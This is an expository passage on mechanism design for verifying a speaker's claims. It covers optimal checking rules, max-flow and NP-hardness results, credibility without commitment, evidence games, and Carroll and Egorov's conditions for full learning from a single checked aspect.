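### More aspects and other kinds of evidence

The L-constraints can be too weak when there are three or more aspects, because they refer only to mistakes and not to the checks that produce them. Sher's programme includes the checks as variables, and it covers any kind of evidence. For each accept state x and each piece of evidence m available there, let β(x, m) be the probability that the listener asks for m after the speaker claims x. Choose μ and β to

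minimise Σ p(z) · μ(z), summed over all states z,

subject to three conditions:

- For every accept state x, μ(x) = 1 − Σ β(x, m), summed over all the evidence m available in x. A truthful speaker in state x loses only if the listener rejects her without asking for evidence.
- For every accept state x and reject state y, μ(y) ≥ Σ β(x, m), summed over the evidence m available in both. An undeserving speaker in state y can claim x, and she wins if the listener asks for something she has.
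- No μ or β is negative.

The values of β in a solution give the listener's best rule. Sher also proved that a listener who can see only one piece of evidence does at least as well with one claim followed by one request as with any longer exchange of claims and questions.

The difference between the two programmes can be large. Take the earlier example in which the number of good aspects must be even, but with n aspects instead of three. The aspects are interchangeable, so the listener can ask for each with the same probability β. He then errs with probability 1 − nβ in each accept state. An undeserving speaker can claim a state that differs from hers in one aspect, which gives her a chance of (n − 1)β. Half the states are accept states, so

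mistake probability = (1 − nβ)/2 + (n − 1)β/2 = (1 − β)/2.

The listener should set β to its maximum, 1/n, which gives a mistake probability of (n − 1)/(2n), or 0.45 with ten aspects. The L-constraints alone would allow 0.25 for any number of aspects.

A fair coin is no longer enough either. With three aspects, the listener asks for each with probability 1/3 and errs with probability 1/3. If he used a fixed number of coin tosses, his probability of error would be a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so it could come close to 1/3 but never equal it.

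### Foresight and maximum flow

Sher's programme is simpler under foresight, because anyone who can forge a deserving speaker's hardest-to-forge piece of evidence can also match the rest of her evidence. Every minimal L therefore contains just two states, one for a deserving speaker and one for an undeserving speaker who can match all her evidence. The listener must either reject the deserving speaker or accept the undeserving one.

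Sher showed that this is a *maximum flow problem*, which means finding the most water that can pass through a network of pipes. In this network, a pipe runs from a source to each accept state, and another runs from each reject state to a drain. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to its state's probability. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each accept state to the reject states that can imitate it. Any water that reaches the drain matches part of an accept state's probability with an equal part of an imitating reject state's, and the listener has to make a mistake about one or the other. His mistake probability is therefore at least the maximum flow.

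One of Sher's examples has four accept states, numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5, and four reject states, numbered 3, 6, 7 and 8. The reject states have probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 1/16 and 3/16, respectively. A speaker in state 3 cannot imitate any accept state.

| Accept state | Probability | Reject states that can imitate it | Flow in a best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/16 | 7 and 8 | 1/16 to each |
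| 2 | 2/16 | 6, 7 and 8 | 2/16 to state 6 |
| 4 | 1/16 | None | None |
| 5 | 2/16 | 8 | 2/16 to state 8 |

The total flow is 6/16. State 1 has 1/16 left over, but the pipes from states 7 and 8 to the drain are already full.

The computation starts with the accept states that have some probability left over, which are 1 and 4. The listener accepts both. He then cannot avoid accepting speakers in states 7 and 8, who can imitate state 1. Only speakers in state 8 can imitate state 5, and he already accepts them, so he can accept state 5 without making another mistake. He rejects state 2 because accepting it would mean accepting state 6 too, which is more probable. His mistakes are in states 2, 7 and 8, and their total probability is 6/16, which equals the maximum flow.

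The two numbers always match because, by the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of pipes that must be cut to separate the source from the drain. Cutting the pipe into an accept state corresponds to rejecting the speaker in that state, and cutting the pipe out of a reject state corresponds to accepting the speaker there. A fixed rule is enough under foresight because the total capacity cut can always be minimized by either cutting each pipe completely or leaving it alone.

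### Why the showing model is harder to solve

The showing model gives the listener fewer options than the checking model, but without foresight its best rule is harder to find. In the showing model, each β in Sher's programme must be 0 or 1, whereas fast methods for linear programmes need variables that can vary continuously.

Sher's proof that the showing problem is NP-hard relates it to the *set cover problem*, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Suppose that qualified applicants hold various certificates, and that for each certificate there is one forger who can produce only that certificate. Each qualified applicant is more probable than all the forgers together, so the employer must accept every qualified applicant. Each certificate he accepts also means accepting one forger. His best rule is therefore to accept the shortest list of certificates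 that includes at least one from every qualified applicant.

With three certificates and three qualified applicants who each hold a different two, the numbers match the majority-of-three example. The employer's shortest list lets in two forgers, while randomly requesting one of two named certificates lets in 1.5 on average. With thousands of certificates, he could find the best random rule by linear programming, but no known method always finds the shortest list quickly.

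Finding a nearly optimal list can be just as hard. Hoefer and colleagues proved this using showing problems in which accept and reject states are equally probable overall. Among these, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where some rule is almost always right from problems where no rule does much better than accepting everyone, which is right half the time.

The listener can do somewhat better if no speaker has more than d pieces of evidence. Hoefer and colleagues first solve a linear programme in which he may accept each piece of evidence partially, at a level between 0 and 1. They then put each piece on the list of accepted evidence at random, with probability equal to its level, and compare the resulting rule with accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. On average over the random draws, the best of these three rules is right at least 1/(2 − 1/d²) times as often as the best possible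 rule. This fraction is about 0.53 for d = 3 and quickly approaches one half as d grows.

Their factor of 1.1 for speakers with at most two pieces of evidence is much stronger, but it bounds how often the listener is right, not how often the listener is wrong, so it is a weak guarantee when mistakes are rare. If the best rule errs 1 percent of the time, a rule within this factor could err 10 percent of the time. Hoefer and colleagues also show that, even for these speakers, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best rule unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt.

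Hoefer and colleagues give fast exact methods for showing problems with only one accept state, and for those in which any two speakers' sets of evidence are either nested or have nothing in common. The problem is much harder when the speaker commits instead of the listener, because it is NP-hard to guarantee her even a small fraction of her best possible chance of acceptance, and that fraction can shrink almost as fast as the number of states grows. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which names the work of Hoefer and colleagues as its closest predecessor, also approaches the problem from the speaker's side.

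Even the fast methods for the checking model become impractical when there are too many states, because their running time grows with the number of states. Twenty aspects that are each good or bad give more than a million states, and Sher's programme has a constraint for every pair of an accept state and a reject state. Symmetry can make such problems manageable. For example, when the number of good aspects must be even, the listener has to choose only one probability.

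## Whether the listener must be bound to the rule

All the rules so far assume that the listener is committed to following them. If he isn't, he can work out which speakers would have said what he heard, and then do whatever looks best. Speakers who expect this may change what they show or claim, and the rule may no longer work.

Glazer and Rubinstein introduce the problem with a television producer who wants a news guest with strong views, whatever they are. The candidate is one of four types, and each type can also stay silent.

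| Type | Probability | Statements she can make | Should he invite her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.2 | Hawkish | Yes |
| Dove | 0.2 | Dovish | Yes |
| Pretender | 0.3 | Hawkish or dovish | No |
| Ignorant | 0.3 | None | No |

Suppose the producer judges each statement only by who could have made it. A dovish statement could come from the dove or the pretender, so he thinks the candidate is a real dove with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and turns her down. He treats a hawkish statement the same way. A silent candidate could be anyone, and only 40 percent of candidates have strong views, so he turns her down too. He therefore rejects everyone and makes a mistake with probability 0.4.

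The listener does better if he announces that he will invite anyone who makes either statement. He then errs only when the candidate is the pretender, so his probability of error is 0.3. When he reasoned case by case, he went wrong because he counted the pretender in full against both statements, although she can make only one.

Whether the listener would follow this rule without commitment depends on what the pretender says. If she always makes the dovish statement, a candidate who makes it is probably the pretender, and he would rather break the rule. If she makes each statement half the time, a dovish statement comes from a real dove with probability 0.2/0.35 = 4/7, so he would invite the candidate.

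The pretender's mix need not be exactly even in Glazer and Rubinstein's example, although they call the even mix a knife-edge condition. The producer will follow the rule if the pretender contributes at most 0.2 to the probability of each statement, so the pretender can make the dovish statement anywhere from a third to two thirds of the time. If the pretender's probability were 0.4 instead of 0.3, only an even mix would work. No mix would work above 0.4, which is also the threshold above which the producer would do better to reject everyone.

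### The credibility theorems

A rule is *credible* if the listener would still want to follow it without commitment, given some best reply of the speaker. Formally, the rule must be the listener's part of a *sequential equilibrium*, in which each party does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the other party's strategy. Glazer and Rubinstein proved a theorem for each of their models:

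- In the showing model with finitely many states, every optimal rule is credible.
- In the checking model with two aspects and finitely many states, the optimal rule that uses at most a fair coin is credible.

In 2014, Sher extended the second theorem to any number of aspects and any kind of evidence, using the rule that his own linear programme produces.

The unit-square example has infinitely many states, but its threshold of 2/3 is also credible because it is the listener's best response to a speaker who always shows her better score.

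These results are unusual because a party that sets the terms for a better-informed one often wants to change them after the other has acted. Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle that would explain why their listener does not want to.

### The bridges argument

Glazer and Rubinstein prove the theorem for the showing model by treating speakers as travellers who want to cross a river. Each statement is a bridge, and each traveller can use only some of the bridges. Only travellers from accept states are welcome on the other side. A gatekeeper cannot tell them from travellers from reject states, but he decides how likely each bridge is to be open. Each traveller goes to a bridge with the best chance of being open among those she can use.

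The gatekeeper wants to maximize the *net flow*, which is the probability of welcome travellers crossing minus that of unwelcome ones. The listener's mistake probability equals the total probability of the accept states minus the net flow, so maximizing the net flow is the same problem as minimizing the listener's mistake probability.

The gatekeeper's policy is credible if travellers can divide themselves among equally good bridges so that he has no reason to change it. Any bridge he sometimes opens must attract at least as many welcome travellers as unwelcome ones, and any bridge he sometimes closes must attract no more welcome travellers than unwelcome ones.

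Suppose that the policy is optimal and the travellers have divided themselves so as to come as close as possible to meeting these conditions, but one open bridge still attracts too many unwelcome travellers. There are two possibilities:

1. Some of them could use another bridge with the same chance of being open. If that bridge has a surplus of welcome travellers, moving a few unwelcome ones there reduces the problem. If it is exactly balanced, a few of its own unwelcome travellers can move on to a third bridge to make room, and so on along a chain. A chain that ends at a bridge with a surplus brings the travellers closer to meeting the conditions, which contradicts the assumption that they were already as close as possible.
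2. No chain leads to a bridge with a surplus. The crowded bridge and those linked to it then attract more unwelcome travellers than welcome ones in total, and the unwelcome ones have nowhere equally good to go. The gatekeeper could increase the net flow by opening all these bridges a little less often, so his policy was not optimal after all.

A similar argument deals with a bridge that is sometimes closed and attracts too many welcome travellers.

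In the television example, the two statements are bridges that are always open. If the pretender always takes the dovish bridge, unwelcome travellers outnumber welcome ones there by 0.1, while welcome travellers outnumber unwelcome ones by 0.2 on the hawkish bridge. If she instead takes the hawkish bridge a third of the time, unwelcome travellers no longer outnumber welcome ones on either bridge. If the pretender's probability were 0.5, the two bridges together would attract 0.4 welcome and 0.5 unwelcome travellers. No way of dividing her between the bridges would make up that difference, so the producer should close both.

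### How often to tell each lie

In the checking model, the listener may have to choose a check at random, and he will do so willingly only if the checks are equally useful to him. Whether they are depends on how often undeserving speakers tell each lie. Glazer and Rubinstein use the dual of their linear programme to find frequencies that make the checks equally useful.

The dual gives each L a weight and maximizes the sum of the weights. The Ls that contain a given state may have a total weight of at most that state's probability. The maximum sum equals the lowest possible mistake probability.

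The weights determine how often the speaker lies. If an L with weight λ contains the reject state x and the accept state y, the speaker in state x claims y with probability λ/p(x). If these probabilities sum to less than one, she tells the truth the rest of the time. In accept states, she always tells the truth.

Consider again the judge who wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses disagree, with three versions of events and nine equally likely states. One solution gives a weight of 1/18 to each of three Ls. Each state has probability 1/9, so the lawyer tells each available lie half the time:

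| Both witnesses give | Claims (1, 2) | Claims (1, 3) | Claims (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Version 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the judge hears the claim (1, 3), it is true with probability 1/2. Otherwise, both witnesses gave version 1 or both gave version 3, each with probability 1/4. Checking either witness would expose one of these two lies and miss the other, so the judge is willing to choose which witness to check by tossing a coin. If that witness gave the claimed version, the whole claim is true with probability 2/3, and the judge releases the suspect. The lawyer is also willing to mix in this way, because each of these lies succeeds half the time.

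The lies must be balanced, because if the only lawyers who falsely claimed (1, 3) were those whose witnesses both gave version 1, the judge would always check the second witness and catch them all.

Under these frequencies, only truthful lawyers make the three reversed claims, (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2). The judge does equally well whether he checks these claims or believes them, but if lawyers expected him to believe them, they would all start using them to lie. Spreading the lies evenly over all six favourable claims avoids this problem. Each claim is then true with probability 2/3, and checking either witness halves the judge's chance of a mistake.

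The dual also explains why a listener might willingly reject a deserving speaker half the time, as he does on the eight-by-seven grid. After such a claim, three possibilities are equally likely: the whole claim is true, only its first part is true, or only its second part is true. The listener errs with probability 1/3 whether he rejects, checks the first part or checks the second.

Under foresight, Sher's maximum flow gives the frequencies. In his example with eight states, the flow into state 8 consists of 1/16 from state 1 and 2/16 from state 5, so a speaker in state 8 claims state 1 a third of the time and state 5 two thirds of the time. Speakers in state 7 always claim state 1, and speakers in state 6 always claim state 2. The listener then has no reason to depart from his rule:

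| Claim | Probability that a deserving speaker makes it | Probability that an undeserving speaker makes it | Listener's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3/16 | 2/16 | Accepts |
| State 2 | 2/16 | 3/16 | Rejects |
| State 4 | 1/16 | 0 | Accepts |
| State 5 | 2/16 | 2/16 | Accepts, though he is indifferent |

### Three possible decisions

Credibility can fail once the listener has a third option. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example that fits an employer who can offer an applicant a senior post, a junior post, or nothing. Every applicant prefers the senior post to the junior one, and the junior one to nothing.

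The applicant is strong and suits the senior post with probability 0.4, and is weak and suits the junior post with probability 0.6. A weak applicant has a poor test result that she can show or hide, while a strong applicant has nothing to show. The employer gets 1 for giving the applicant the right post, −1 for giving her the wrong one, and 0 for turning her away.

His best rule without lotteries is to give the junior post to anyone who shows a poor result and turn everyone else away. Weak applicants then reveal themselves, and his average payoff is 0.6. But he now knows that anyone who shows nothing is strong, so he would rather give her the senior post. If weak applicants expected that, they would hide their results.

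Without commitment, the listener's payoff is 0.2 in every equilibrium, which is no better on average than if he gave everyone the junior post. Enough weak applicants must hide their results to make him unwilling to give the senior post to everyone who shows nothing.

A lottery can improve the committed rule. Suppose a weak applicant is indifferent between the junior post and an even chance of the senior post. The employer can then give applicants who show nothing the senior post half the time, and weak applicants are still willing to show their results. This raises his payoff to 0.8, but the rule also requires commitment, because he would prefer to give the senior post every time to applicants who show nothing.

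Both theorems, that the listener needs no lottery and that he needs no commitment, therefore fail in the same example. Sher showed in 2011 that both hold, even with more than two actions, if the listener's payoff is a concave transformation of the speaker's. This means that in any given state, the curve of his payoff plotted against hers never bends upwards. With only two actions, the plot has just two points, which lie on a straight line, so the condition always holds.

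The condition fails in the employer's problem when the applicant is strong. As her outcome improves from rejection to the junior post to the senior post, his payoff goes from 0 to −1 to 1. When the applicant is weak, his payoff goes from 0 to 1 to −1, which satisfies the condition.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, suggest a broader condition. Among all the lotteries that the speaker likes equally, one must be best for the listener in every state. Concavity guarantees this because a certain outcome is then always at least as good for the listener as any of these lotteries. The condition can also hold when all the curves bend upwards, because a lottery between the two extreme outcomes is then always best. The employer's problem fails this condition too, because he would rather give a strong applicant an even chance of the senior post than the junior post for certain, but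 prefers the reverse for a weak applicant.

### Speakers who can show everything

Commitment makes even less difference in the *evidence games* that Hart and colleagues study. The speaker can reveal all or part of her evidence, and the listener chooses a reward instead of saying yes or no. The speaker always wants a higher reward, while the listener wants to set it as close as possible to the right one.

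In one of their examples, a professor negotiates her salary with a dean. With probability 1/2 she has no evidence about her value, and her average value is then 60. With probability 1/4 she has good evidence and is worth 90, and with probability 1/4 she has bad evidence and is worth 30. She shows good evidence and hides bad evidence. The dean pays her 90 if she shows good evidence and 50 if she shows none, because 50 is the average value of professors who show none.

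Committing to salaries in advance would not help the listener. To get a professor to show bad evidence, he would have to pay her at least as much as professors who show nothing. But she is worth less than they are on average, so paying her that much would move salaries further from what the professors are worth.

Hart and colleagues prove that in evidence games, the best outcome the listener can achieve by committing to a rule is also the only equilibrium outcome without commitment, provided that speakers lean slightly towards the truth. This means that a speaker reveals everything when hiding something would not earn her more, and that there is a tiny chance she reveals everything even when hiding something would.

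Without this leaning, a worse equilibrium can exist. Suppose one in five of the professors with good evidence also has bad evidence, which she can hide. There is an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. He would take any good evidence as a sign that the professor was probably hiding something bad, so a professor with only good evidence gains nothing by showing it. If professors lean towards the truth, he must instead assume that unexpected good evidence comes from someone who has nothing else to show.

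Glazer and Rubinstein's speakers can show only one fact, so they often cannot reveal everything. The pretender, for example, cannot make both statements. Hart and colleagues point out that only half of their result holds in this case. An optimal rule always corresponds to an equilibrium, but some equilibria may be worse for the listener.

Commitment can also matter when speakers want different things. Suppose there are only two equally likely professors, one worth 60 with no evidence and one worth 30 with bad evidence. The second wants a salary as close as possible to 50 because higher pay would bring unwelcome duties. If the dean can't commit to a rule, she hides her evidence and he pays both 45. If he can commit to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none, she shows it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. He then pays her what she is worth, and his error with the other professor is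 still 15.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) considers a sender who wants to both inform and persuade the receiver. Without commitment, even a small desire to persuade can greatly reduce how much the receiver learns.

### Equilibria that leave the listener worse off

Even when a rule is credible, a listener who isn't bound to it may not end up following it. In another equilibrium of the television example, every candidate stays silent and the producer rejects them all. He would assume that anyone who unexpectedly made a statement was the pretender, so nobody gains by speaking. His mistake probability is 0.4, the same as when he judged each statement only by who could have made it.

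Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that, in the checking model, sequential equilibrium lets the listener believe anything after a claim that no speaker was expected to make. This makes credibility a fairly weak requirement, and they do not regard it as essential to a plausible rule.

The majority-of-three example also has more than one equilibrium. In one, the applicant names two jobs and the employer calls one of them at random. His mistake probability is 3/16, and he has no reason to do anything else. In another, he ignores what she says, calls any of her three former employers at random and hires her if the reference is good. Applicants then have no reason to say anything informative, and his mistake probability is 1/4.

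Ball and Gao study what a speaker can gain from talking to a listener who has made no commitment. Their buyer faces a fixed price and values the product more if more of its N attributes are good. The earlier arrangement, in which the seller names her k best attributes and the buyer inspects one of them at random, is a *top-k equilibrium* if neither side would gain by acting differently. Here k is less than N, and the seller does not rank the attributes she names or say whether they are good.

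If only one of three attributes is good, the chance of a sale is 1 when the seller names one attribute, 1/2 when she names two and 1/3 when she says nothing. She would therefore like to name just one, but the buyer will play along only if the price meets two conditions:

- It must be at least the product's expected value when a named attribute turns out to be bad. Otherwise, he would buy even after finding a fault.
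- It must be at most the expected value when a named attribute is good and an unnamed one is bad. Otherwise, he would rather inspect an attribute that the seller did not name.

The second condition matters because the listener can sometimes gain by departing from the rule. If the applicant in the majority-of-three example names only her best job, the employer does better to call one of the other two former employers. A good reference from either would prove that she did well in at least two jobs, and relying on it would cut his probability of a mistake from 3/8 to 3/16. Naming one job is therefore not an equilibrium in this example.

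To see how the price matters, suppose each of three attributes is independently good or bad with equal chance, and each good attribute is worth $1 to the buyer. The two conditions then give the price ranges in the first two rows:

| What the seller does | Prices at which the buyer plays along | Chance of a sale if one attribute is good | Overall chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names her best attribute | $0 to $1.33 | 1 | 7/8 |
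| Names her best two | $0.60 to $1.67 | 1/2 | 11/16 |
| Says nothing | $1 to $2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At prices up to $1, the buyer will buy without hearing from the seller, even if the attribute he inspects is bad, so she cannot gain by talking. Above $2 he never buys. Ball and Gao prove that the seller can gain from talking only when the price is too high for the buyer to accept a product after finding a fault at random, but no higher than the upper limit for naming all but one of the attributes. In this example, the price must be above $1 and at most $1.67.

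At the upper limit of each top-k range, the seller gets all the benefit from the conversation. The buyer is no better off than if he had inspected a random attribute, and no equilibrium is worse for him.

If the seller can also choose the price before she learns the product's quality, she should set it at one of these upper limits or at one of the two prices where the buyer's behaviour would change if they could not talk, which are $1 and $2 in the example. There, she does best by charging $1.33 and naming one attribute, which earns her about $1.17 on average. Without talking to the buyer, she would earn at most $1, either by always selling at $1 or by selling half the time at $2.

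## Learning a whole report from one checked dimension

So far, the listener has needed only to reach the right verdict. He might instead want to learn every aspect of the state while still checking only one. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows when this is possible, which depends on how much the speaker gains from each impression she could make.

In the model, the state is a list of n numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each aspect and each zero or more. The speaker sends a message, and the listener checks one aspect, learns its exact value, and then forms a belief about the whole list. If the listener becomes certain that the state is a, the speaker receives V(a). The function V never falls when an aspect improves, and it is 0 when every aspect is 0. If the speaker is a job applicant, V(a) might be the salary for someone with skills a.

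The listener commits to a rule for choosing the check, but he cannot change V. For example, an interviewer may choose which skill to test but have to report honestly to a supervisor who sets the salary. *Full learning* means that the listener ends up certain of the true state, whatever that state is and whichever aspect he checks.

### Letting the applicant choose the odds

Carroll and Egorov begin with a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate's skills in maths and coding, x and y, are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and she wants the firm to believe that x + y is as high as possible. The firm has time for one test. If she chooses the subject, she will choose her better one, as in the unit-square example, and the firm will learn only an upper limit about her other skill.

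The firm can learn both skills exactly by letting her choose the probability of each test. It expects her to ask for a maths test with probability x/(x + y), where x is her maths skill and y is her coding skill. If her skills are 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding, she asks for a probability of 2/3, and the firm infers that she is twice as good at maths as at coding. The firm then picks the test at random with those probabilities. If she scores 0.6 in maths, it infers that her coding skill is 0.3, and if she instead takes the coding test and scores 0.3, it infers that her maths skill is 0.6.

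She could try to look better by asking for different odds. Suppose she asks for each test with probability 1/2, as if she were equally good at both. After a maths score of 0.6, the firm believes her total is 1.2, but after a coding score of 0.3 it believes her total is only 0.6. The average is 0.9, which is her true total. Other requests give the same average:

| Probability of a maths test | Total inferred from a maths score of 0.6 | Total inferred from a coding score of 0.3 | Average |
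|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2/3 (truthful) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

If she asks the firm to give the maths test with probability q, the firm infers a total of x/q from a maths score of x. It gives that test with probability q, so the test adds exactly x to her average inferred total, and the coding test likewise adds exactly y. More extreme requests can only hurt her. If she asks to take the maths test for certain, the firm concludes that she has no coding skill. If her request and score together imply a skill above 1, the firm knows that she lied and has no reason to believe so high a total.

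An applicant who cares only about her average has no reason to lie, but no strong reason to tell the truth. If she dislikes risk, her reason to tell the truth is stronger, because a truthful request gives her 0.9 for certain while a false one gives her a gamble. For example, if her payoff is the square root of the total, a truthful request gives her 0.949 and a request for even odds gives her 0.935 on average. Carroll and Egorov prove more generally that a rule that achieves full learning still does so if V is replaced by an increasing, concave function of V.

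The firm does not need to know how common each level of skill is. It also does not need to commit to the odds of running each test. It expects to learn the same thing from either one, so it is willing to choose between them at random, using the odds she asked for.

The firm cannot use any other odds when V is the sum. An applicant with 0.6 in maths and no coding skill could copy the request of an applicant with 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding. The firm would then value her at 0.9 whenever it tested maths, but she would get 0.6 by being honest. To deter her, the firm must test maths with probability at most 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. To deter an applicant who has only the coding skill, it must test coding with probability at most 1/3. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they must be 2/3 and 1/3.

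### Skills that replace or reinforce each other

When V is a sum, an improvement in one skill is worth the same at every level of the other skill. V is *submodular* if a given improvement in one aspect is worth no more when the other aspects are higher, as when one skill can substitute for another. It is *supermodular* if the improvement is worth no less when the other aspects are higher, as when each skill makes the other more useful, and strictly supermodular if it is always worth more. A sum is both submodular and supermodular.

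With two aspects, Carroll and Egorov's theorem is that full learning is possible if and only if, for every state,

V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

The reason is again that the firm must deter two imitators, each of whom has only one of the skills she claims. The more the two skills are worth together than separately, the more each imitator gains if the firm happens to test the skill she has. For a claim of 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding, the firm can deter both imitators under some payoff functions but not others, even if a liar whom it catches gets nothing:

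| V(x, y) | Both skills | Maths only | Coding only | Probabilities of a maths test that deter both imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better skill | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| x + y − xy | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| x + y | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| Worse skill | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| xy | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | None |

If two independent attempts at a task succeed with probabilities x and y, at least one succeeds with probability x + y − xy, and both succeed with probability xy. A firm can learn everything from a single test if it needs only one success, but not if it needs both.

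The firm's original method fails when V is the product of the two skills. An honest applicant with skills of 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.18. Suppose she instead asks for even odds of each test. After a maths test, the firm believes both her skills are 0.6, which gives her 0.36. After a coding test, it believes both are 0.3, which gives her 0.09. Her average is 0.225, so she prefers to lie.

No other method works for the product. An applicant with only one skill gets nothing by being honest, so she will claim the other skill too unless the firm is certain to test it. To deter both applicants who only know maths and applicants who only know coding, the firm would have to test both skills for certain, but it can test only one.

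Carroll and Egorov (2017), in an earlier version of *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, explain the contrast by comparing the better skill with the worse one. When only the better skill matters, the firm can test the skill that the applicant says is better. That test measures what the firm is paying for and catches anyone who exaggerates that skill. When only the worse skill matters and the firm tests the skill she says is worse, she has a reason to exaggerate the other one. But the firm can't tell which skill is worse without knowing both.

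### More than two aspects

With more aspects, the listener also has to deter speakers who have several of the aspects they claim but not all of them. For any set S of aspects, let a_S be the state that matches a on the aspects in S and is zero on the rest. Full learning is possible if and only if

V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S · V(a_S), summed over all sets S,

for every state a and every choice of non-negative weights λ_S such that, for each aspect, the weights of the sets that contain it add up to 1.

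To see why this condition is necessary, let pᵢ be the probability that the listener checks aspect i after the speaker claims a. A speaker in state a_S can make the same claim, and she passes if he checks an aspect in S. To deter her, he needs

V(a) · Σ pᵢ ≤ V(a_S), where the sum runs over the aspects in S.

Multiplying each of these inequalities by λ_S and adding them gives each pᵢ a total weight of 1. Since the pᵢ add up to 1, the left side becomes V(a). Conversely, if no checking probabilities satisfied all the inequalities, linear programming duality would provide weights that violate the condition. Deterring the speakers in the states a_S is enough, because anyone who is truthful about the same aspects but has more to offer on the others gets at least as much from honesty as the speaker in a_S does.

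In one example with three skills, considering one skill at a time would be misleading. An applicant either has or lacks each skill, and V is 1 if she has one or two skills and 2 if she has all three. The three skills are worth 3 in total when held separately, so the firm can deter applicants who have just one. But an applicant who has two skills and claims all three gets 2 unless the firm tests the missing one. She gets 1 by being honest, so the firm must test the missing skill at least half the time. Any skill could be the missing one, and the firm cannot test each of the three at least half the time. In the theorem, this corresponds to a weight of 1/2 on each pair of skills, which makes the right side 1.5 and the left side 2.

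When V is submodular, the listener can find suitable probabilities by adding the claimed aspects one at a time, in any fixed order. He checks each aspect with a probability equal to the amount it adds to V, divided by V(a). A liar who is truthful only about the aspects in S gets, on average, the sum of what those aspects add. Because the aspects are substitutes, each adds no more on top of her false claims than it would add without them, so her average is at most V(a_S), which is no more than she would get by being honest.

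When V is strictly supermodular, a state in which every aspect is positive is worth more than the sum of its aspects' separate values, so the listener cannot deter every speaker who has only one positive aspect. Carroll and Egorov leave open how much the listener can learn in such cases.

### What happens to a liar

The theorem assumes that after catching a lie, the listener believes the worst about every aspect, including the one he has just measured. The speaker's payoff is then zero even if the check shows that she has some skill. Carroll and Egorov suggest several ways to interpret this assumption. A firm might refuse to hire anyone it catches lying, or an insurer might be allowed to reject a whole claim if one part is false. The check might reveal only whether the aspect has the claimed value. Or the listener might have a tiny doubt about the check's accuracy.

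They also consider a stricter condition, *trusted verification*, under which the listener must believe what the check shows. If he catches the speaker lying, he can still assume that every unchecked aspect is zero, but he must give the speaker credit for the checked aspect.

Suppose only the better of two skills matters and there is no upper limit on skill. An applicant with a skill of 1 in each subject claims 1 in maths and 2 in coding. If the firm counts maths first and then coding, each raises her claimed value by 1, so the firm tests each with probability 1/2. She gets 2 if it tests maths. If the firm gives her nothing when it tests coding and catches the lie, she averages 1 over the two tests, the same as by being honest. If it has to give her credit for her actual coding skill of 1, she averages 1.5 and prefers to lie. The firm can fix this by always testing the skill she says is better.

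Carroll and Egorov prove that such a remedy exists for every submodular V, but their proof does not give a formula for the probabilities. Full learning remains impossible when V is strictly supermodular, even with a harsher penalty.

Trusted verification makes a difference for some functions in between. In an example from the 2017 version, each of two skills can be absent, basic or advanced, and V takes these values:

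| | Second skill absent | Second skill basic | Second skill advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First skill absent | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| First skill basic | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| First skill advanced | 8 | 9 | 12 |

If applicants caught lying get nothing, the firm can test each skill half the time whenever an applicant claims both. A liar then averages at most 6, less than the 7 that anyone with a skill can get honestly.

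Suppose that, under trusted verification, an applicant with one advanced skill and one basic skill claims that both are advanced. She gains 3 if the firm tests the advanced skill but loses only 2 if it tests the basic one, because the firm must still credit her with that skill. To deter her, the firm must test the basic skill at least 60 percent of the time. Deterring an applicant with the skill levels reversed requires testing the other skill just as often, and the firm cannot test both 60 percent of the time. With two aspects, full learning requires that the product of the two liars' gains not exceed the product of their losses. Here the gains multiply to 9 and the losses to 4, so full learning is impossible.

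The firm does not need to punish anyone in the original hiring example, because almost any combination of request and score could come from an honest applicant. Carroll and Egorov extend this method to smooth submodular functions whose slopes lie between two positive bounds. Each set of requested probabilities corresponds to a curve of possible states that starts at zero. If the speaker asks the listener to check an aspect with probability 0.7, that aspect accounts for 70 percent of every rise in V along the curve. The listener can then use the checked value to work out where the state lies on the curve. When V is the sum of the skills, the curves are straight lines.

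This version is also less sensitive to small errors. If a rule punishes every mismatch, an honest applicant who claims a skill of 3 and scores 2.99 loses everything. If she reports only her relative skills, the same error changes the firm's estimate only slightly. In the 2017 paper, Carroll and Egorov show for one family of skill distributions that the firm's belief approaches the truth as the random error in the test shrinks. The odds of testing each skill then differ a little from her relative skills, because the firm more often tests skills it was more uncertain about beforehand.

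### Why a verdict brings the mistakes back

Full learning is compatible with the L-principle, under which a listener who can check one aspect often cannot avoid mistakes, because the two results involve different speaker payoffs. When the listener accepts or rejects, V is 1 in accept states and 0 in reject states, and few functions of this kind satisfy Carroll and Egorov's condition.

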